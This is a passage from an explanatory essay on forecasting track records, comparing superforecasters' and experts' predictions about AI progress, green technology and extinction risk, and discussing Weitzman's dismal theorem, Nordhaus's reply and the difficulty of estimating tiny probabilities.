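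But both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better score on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

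People who did well on these short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The institute had hoped that accuracy on the questions would show whose long-range odds to trust, but it didn't.

### Almost everyone underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, extended the comparison to October 2026 and scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

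| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd, more hopeful than most) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, well above average) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
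| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some of Todd's forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched publicly in November 2025. Its 339 members come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and they answer new questions about once a month. This works better than a single tournament because people can learn from their mistakes while the panel is still running, as Todd did. He says he had been averaging the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and that his forecasts improved once he stopped.

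AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and only one of the five settled by September had come true, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. But famous people's boldest remarks aren't representative of forecasts in general, and several of these failed on timing.

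Forecasts about society have been much less reliable than forecasts about AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 essay by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would learn to write themselves notes and then become agents that carry out tasks, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly didn't. Nardo thinks the successful forecasters had an easy method, which was to take straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction, but no such graph exists for politics.

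### Whether caution about scarcity misled people about AI

It probably did, but only about part of the problem. Forecasters learned from the record of Tetlock's experts that people expect too much change, and the public learned from the failed predictions of Ehrlich and others that doom doesn't arrive. Both lessons gave people reason to discount anyone who said machines would soon do research mathematics.

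Fewer people drew the opposite lesson from the resource cases, that experts underrate technical progress. Jevons, Ehrlich and Hubbert all went wrong because they underestimated what engineers and farmers could achieve. Anyone who had learned this lesson would have been better prepared for 2026, though hydrogen shows that it doesn't always hold either. Most of the difference between AI and hydrogen may be that companies were willing to multiply their AI spending every year, while hydrogen had few buyers.

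Underrating what AI can do is a different mistake from underrating the harm. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they have been right. So far, the economists who extrapolated 2% annual growth have been more accurate than those who expected explosive growth. Todd himself wrote that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while.

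If the sceptics were confident because they expected AI to progress slowly, faster progress should raise their estimates of the risk. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, while the experts gave 9%. A sceptic might think, to use invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of AI far beyond human ability by 2100, and a 2% chance that it would then wipe out humanity. That gives a 0.4% chance of extinction, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress raises the 20% to 80%, the result is 1.6%, still only about half the experts' figure for extinction. The rest of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, which mathematics tests can't settle.

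### The dismal theorem

Even people who agree on the odds of a disaster can disagree about how much weight to give it. In 2009 Martin Weitzman, the Harvard economist who had commented on Nordhaus's criticism of World3, published the best-known argument on this, which he called the dismal theorem.

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Weitzman asked what happens to the sum when the worst outcomes are very unlikely but very bad. Economists assume that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In a common version of this assumption, if your income halves, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to you. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that climate change halves everyone's income. Each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before in the thin-tailed case below, and half as likely in the fat-tailed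 case.

| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Thin tail: chance | Thin tail: value × chance | Fat tail: chance | Fat tail: value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 | 1 in 200 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 1 in 400 | 0.16 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 1 in 800 | 0.32 |
| 1/1,024 | about 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 | 1 in 51,200 | 20 |

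With the thin tail, the products shrink and add up to about 0.07. With the fat tail, each product is twice the one before, so the sum has no limit. Taken literally, this result means people should give up almost everything they have today to protect an extra dollar of income in the worst futures.

Weitzman argued that the tail for climate change is fat, because nobody has seen the Earth warm this quickly and a few studies aren't enough to rule out extreme results. Based on research at the time, he put the chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C at 5%.

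Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. People don't behave as though the second condition were true, since they cross roads and drive cars, accepting a tiny chance of death for a small gain. He added that the same reasoning would require unlimited spending to prevent an asteroid strike, or any other unlikely catastrophe someone could describe. In his own climate model, disaster came only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments did nothing as it happened.

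Weitzman agreed that the infinite sum should not be taken literally. One can stop at some worst outcome, such as the end of civilisation, and give that a large but finite value. But the answer then depends on where one stops. In the fat-tailed columns, stopping when income has fallen to a sixteenth gives a total of 0.6, and stopping at 1/1,024 gives about 41. He concluded that economists should be less confident in calculations that leave out the tail, which seems right. Nordhaus is right that the theorem can't determine how much to spend, or how to divide the money between climate, asteroids and AI.

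Better evidence can lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, estimated about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 5°C of warming, whereas Weitzman had given the same chance to warming of more than 7°C. The panel's estimate combined measurements of recent warming, ancient climates and clouds. Researchers have nothing comparable to measure when they estimate the risk of extinction by AI.

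### Whether anyone can estimate a tiny chance

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argues that skill at the ordinary questions in forecasting tournaments means nothing for rare and enormous events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, conceded part of this. Tournament questions had odds between about 10% and 90%, and there are sound statistical reasons to expect forecasters' advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But they argue that nobody can prepare for everything, and that anyone who takes one remote danger seriously and ignores another has already judged their probabilities. Without such judgements, any group with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

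They also used rough figures from the tournaments to estimate how many false alarms caution produces. To catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters must also sound the alarm for half of the harmless ones. To catch 99%, they must sound it for 90% of the harmless ones. If one threat in a hundred is real, about 99 of every 100 such alarms will be false. A very cautious society would therefore produce a long list of failed warnings.

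Estimates of small probabilities depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 5%. It gave others a scale of odds that marked familiar rare events, such as a lightning strike, for comparison, and their median answer was 1 in 15 million. The difference suggests that respondents had no settled opinion, and some of the gap between 0.38% and 3% may have the same cause.

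Checking whether estimates of 1 in 1,000 are accurate takes thousands of questions, since 3,000 of them should produce about three events. No human panel could answer that many carefully, but software might. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that the open problem is how quickly their skill declines on unusual ones, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chance of another. If programs proved well calibrated on thousands of rare events, their estimates of extinction risk would deserve more weight than anyone's do now. Even then, the longest tests would cover a few years, while the extinction forecasts extend to 2100.
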